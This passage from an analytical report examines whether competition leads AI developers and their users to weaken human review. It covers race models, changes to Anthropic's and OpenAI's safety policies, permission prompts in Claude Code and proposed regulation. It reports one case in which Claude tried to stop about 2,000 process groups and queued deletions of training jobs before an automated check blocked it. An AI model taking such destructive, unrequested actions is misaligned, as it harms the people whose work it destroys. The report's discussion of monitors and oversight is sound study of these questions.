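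Volume hardly matters for releases, where the main cost of human review is delay. Suppose a new model will earn $50 million a week, and 100 testers who cost $300,000 a year each spend two months on it. The testers cost $5 million and the delay costs about $430 million. As with Meta's product reviews, the delay costs more if customers would leave for a rival, so competition should matter more here than at the other two checkpoints. Liability should encourage developers to keep human review, but the worst harms they themselves warn of would exceed any company's assets, leaving even the largest developer judgment proof.

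### Too few developers to compare

The claim that large firms remove human review before small ones is almost impossible to test among frontier developers because there are so few of them. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) lists the companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. If these six removed a human review step in random order, the three largest would still go first one time in twenty, so even that result would be weak evidence for the claim. At least two of the three largest would be among the first three half the time, so a pattern with one exception would be little or no evidence.

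Nearly all companies that build frontier AI are large. A company that can't afford to train a frontier model has no frontier release to review, just as small firms that couldn't afford fast software left market making. Developers' customers vary in size, so they provide a better test of whether large firms remove human review before small ones.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how rivalry could lead developers to neglect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up. Several teams race to build an AI system powerful enough to transform the world. Each team *i* has a capability *cᵢ* between 0 and μ, which reflects its talent and money. It chooses a level of safety *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster.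 Safety takes time, so a team's score is

cᵢ − sᵢ,

and the highest score wins. In a disaster every team gets 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up and *s* the leader's safety. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then expect to get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile when *es* is greater than Δ, so the safest the leader can be without inviting it is

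s = Δ / e,

or 1 if that comes to more than 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If enmity then rises to 1, it reaches 80%.

More teams make the race closer. If the capabilities of *n* teams fall at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two is μ / (*n* + 1). The table shows the resulting average chance of disaster when enmity is 1.

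| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Capability counts as much as safety (μ = 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Capability counts four times as much (μ = 4) | 23% | 45% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that can't tell how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety just enough to beat them.

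The model supports the claim that competition makes developers less careful, but goes against the claim that it affects large firms more. The runner-up chooses a safety level of *s* − Δ, so the weaker team is always the less careful one. If larger developers are more capable, competition pushes smaller developers harder, as it did in the earlier extension to firms of unequal size.

It makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that safety always reduces speed, that a disaster hurts everyone equally, and that no customer or government intervenes. Later work has relaxed or challenged several of these.

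*To regulate or not* (2019) models the AI race as a series of rounds and distinguishes short races from long ones. Developers that follow safety procedures spend resources and move more slowly, while the risk falls only on those that skip them. That assumption is reasonable for a security breach that ruins the company responsible, but not for a system that escapes everyone's control.

For shared disasters, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that developers race however large the possible loss. To see how this can happen, suppose the first system has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster whoever builds it, the disaster would inflict a loss of *D* on everyone, and being first is worth *V*. The first developer expects *V* − *pD* and the second expects −*pD*. The difference is *V*, so *D* doesn't affect the decision to race.

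That depends on the rival continuing to race whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be overestimated, so restraint can be in a racer's own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries towards a moratorium. A government may find this more persuasive than a company would, since a company has investors to satisfy and bears less of the harm.

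Competition might also favour safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the earlier notation, *g* is negative, with recruits in place of customers. This is one executive's account, and it reflects well on his company. But it is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and can see more of a developer's practices than customers can.

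### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have accounted for competition in their own rules. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and 11 others have since followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pausing development if a model reached a certain capability level before adequate safeguards were ready.

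The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would also press the American government to act. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

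Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it might relax if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, it starts with more modest safeguards and promises to do more in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. It does not promise to delay if a careless rival has caught up or is ahead.

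This is close to what the race model predicts, since the leader uses its lead to work on safety and can no longer do so once the lead is gone.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

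This is the most direct evidence in any of the industries examined here that a large firm loosened a check because of its rivals, but it has three limits. First, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it acted on a loss it expected and never cancelled a pause. That still counts as competitive pressure. Second, the company had other reasons to loosen the check. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A monopolist would have had the same incentive. Third, Anthropic's explanation may be self-serving, because blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise was too expensive.

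People still decide on each release. The chief executive and a designated safety officer must approve Anthropic's risk reports, as must its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the case for proceeding depends heavily on what other developers are doing. This adds a layer of review, but the reviewers no longer have a rule for when to stop. New York's garages likewise kept their inspectors when rivals opened nearby, but became slightly more lenient.

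Critics see a broken promise, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a commitment to pause that they doubted Anthropic would ever have kept. They welcomed the new risk reports, though Anthropic mostly grades itself in them. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

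The evidence on testing is more ambiguous. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. People familiar with the tests linked the change to pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and telling them apart would require knowing whether the shorter tests found as many problems.

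Later entrants don't all behave alike. xAI, founded in 2023, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the omission. But Anthropic was also a late entrant and much smaller than Google when it published the first safety framework. With so few companies to compare, their founders' views may explain these differences better than their size or age.

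### AI agents inside the developer

Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as they had on average between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If colleagues used to spend five hours a week reading one engineer's code, reading it as carefully would now take them forty. AI developers therefore face the same problem as a large online platform, in that the work grows faster than the number of people who could check it.

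Companies can use software to do some of the checking. Under its "eyes on everything" plan, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also runs its coding tool, Claude Code, internally in "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks risky actions and allows the rest. In one session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check caught the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example and doesn't report how many dangerous actions got through internally.

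Competition probably adds to this pressure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). A developer that lost all of that gain by insisting on human checks would need a year to get as far as its rival got in about six months. But a developer without rivals would want faster research too, and there are no data comparing how developers under more and less competitive pressure review their agents' work.

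Recent delays suggest that competition leaves companies some choice. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the meantime. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. No law required these close rivals to slow down, but both pauses were short and came within a few months of each other, so neither company had to fall far behind.

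### Users who stop approving

The best data on human review of AI agents come from people who write software with Claude Code. By default, the tool used to ask for permission before it ran a command, but many experienced users turned this off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users let the tool act without approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% after about 750 sessions, but experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, 9% of the time compared with 5%. They had partly replaced approving actions in advance with supervising the tool as it worked.

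Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who kept the permission prompts approved 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. A controlled study that Anthropic paid for is more informative. In it, 1,053 professional testers used the tool, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

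The people added little. They caught six commands that the software missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands rather than 937. Their attention also faded, and they went from rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A company that sells the tool has an interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have hurt them, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose different modes may do different work.

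Even so, the experiment is strong evidence of nominal review, and the case-level rule (review when P × L × D > c) explains why it develops. Suppose reading a prompt takes five seconds of a programmer's time, worth 8.3 cents at $60 an hour, and one command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage. If the programmer catches 17% of harmful commands, reading a prompt prevents an average of 8.5 cents of damage, slightly more than the time is worth. If the detection rate is 5%, reading prevents only 2.5 cents of damage, and the programmer is better off skipping the prompt, whatever the firm's size.

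Users push back when the question is worth their time. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A person who approves a plan is like a trader who approves a large order and leaves its many small parts to software. Companies could preserve more human review by asking users to approve plans than by asking them to approve every command.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which software rather than a person approves the tool's actions, the default for individuals and for its Team plan. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking a person. Organisations on the Enterprise plan, which tend to be larger, still had to opt in, so that their administrators had time to review the change. Small customers therefore lost the human approval step by default before large ones did. This is evidence against the claim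 that large firms remove human review first, but it is limited because Anthropic set the order and any customer can change the setting. Some large customers, such as a team at Adobe, had already switched to auto mode.

The table sorts the main changes by what they reveal about competition.

| Change | Explanation given | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | The company cites rivals and weak regulation | Competition as a cause, by the company's own account |
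| OpenAI shortens its tests | Insiders cite rivals; OpenAI cites automation | Competition as a partial cause |
| Anthropic's engineers ship far more code | Better AI agents | Timing only |
| Claude Code stops asking by default | Users approved almost everything | Timing only |

The last two happened during intense competition, but they would make sense without it. None of the four lets us compare large firms with small ones under the same pressure, so none supports the claim that competition pushes large firms to remove human review before small ones.

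### Slowing every developer at once

If developers neglect safety because their rivals might, a rule that binds them all should help more than one company's promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". The November essay proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the overall pace.

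The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model can help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. A developer 45 days ahead of its nearest rival would fall 15 days behind if it alone waited 60 days. If a law made both wait, the developer would keep its 45-day lead, so the rule removes the competitive reason for skipping the wait. A rival beyond the law's reach would bring that reason back. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

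Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own, which Amodei says may get longer. Reuters, in the Straits Times report, takes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure and the need to keep pace. That fits the race model, but it is the news agency's interpretation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add 84 days in total, compared with a year or more under Amodei's own recommendation. A waiting period also only gives people time to examine a model and doesn't ensure that anyone does.

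Evaluators inside the company address that problem. With much the same access as employees, they could see whether the people who sign off on a model had read the evidence. METR has begun such work at Anthropic. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who is there by invitation can report nominal review but can't end it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that a company winning the race is a poor choice to design the rules.

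Amodei's November proposal partly answers the first objection. It would let the government block a training run as well as a release if a model reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. In their own essay, published the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capabilities but didn't say who would enforce them. Without an enforcer, those limits would be as hard to keep as the agreement to limit automation in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

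David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), a charge that large companies want rules that burden their smaller rivals. In September, he had argued that developers didn't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026) and told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

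The charge is partly right, because the fixed cost of compliance is harder on small developers, as it is on small lenders. But the most restrictive part of the plan depends on capability, so it would apply to the leading developers first, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A company can slow down on its own for a few weeks, as the recent pauses show, but nothing yet suggests that one would give up its lead.

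Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside Anthropic have responded coolly to the proposals.

### Auditors and disclosure

The White House accord relies on the companies themselves. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". In December the White House said the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors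 may start before they know which standards to apply.

An outside auditor can detect when human review is only nominal if the contract lets it see how long reviewers spend and what they reject. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors competing for six very large clients could be tempted into leniency, as rating agencies may have been. That temptation would be weaker if the government assigned the auditors or paid them from a common fund.

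Three states have passed laws that go beyond voluntary commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, and must report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's similar law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

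These laws mostly work through disclosure. A published framework lets customers, recruits and journalists notice when a developer weakens a check. Anthropic's critics could object to the end of its pause commitment because the commitment was public. Disclosure does less to counter competitive pressure, because a developer can publish a weak framework and follow it. Fines won't change much either, since New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

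Illinois's audits address review that exists in name only more directly, because an auditor can compare what a company does with what it has published. But the audits will start more than a year after the first frameworks under the law, and by then AI agents may be doing a much larger share of the work inside developers.

### What a revenue threshold misses

A $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups the fixed cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. A company like that could train a very capable model and use it internally for years before it reached $500 million in revenue. In the race model, it might also be the most dangerous kind of competitor, one that is behind and has to take risks to catch up.

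A small developer can also adapt a model that a larger company has published for anyone to download, or train its own on a stronger model's answers. Either costs far less than training a frontier model from scratch. A threshold based on capability would cover such a company, but the government would have to test models to know which ones qualify. A threshold based on computing power is easier to check but would miss a capable model trained with little computing power. A rule that covered any company meeting either a revenue threshold or one of these two would leave fewer gaps but would burden more small firms.

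These laws do not cover the firms that use the models. Suppose an insurer with 20 employees rents a frontier model and lets it refuse claims. The developer may have published its framework, hired an auditor and reported every incident, but its duties concern catastrophic risks, not wrongly refused claims for broken boilers. Insurance law and the insurer's own staff determine whether a person reads each claim.

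Whether a firm keeps human review can also depend on a default setting. When Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, it changed how thousands of customers reviewed an agent's work, including many too small to meet any threshold. If the insurer's software comes with automatic refusals switched on, the owner may never decide whether to have human review.
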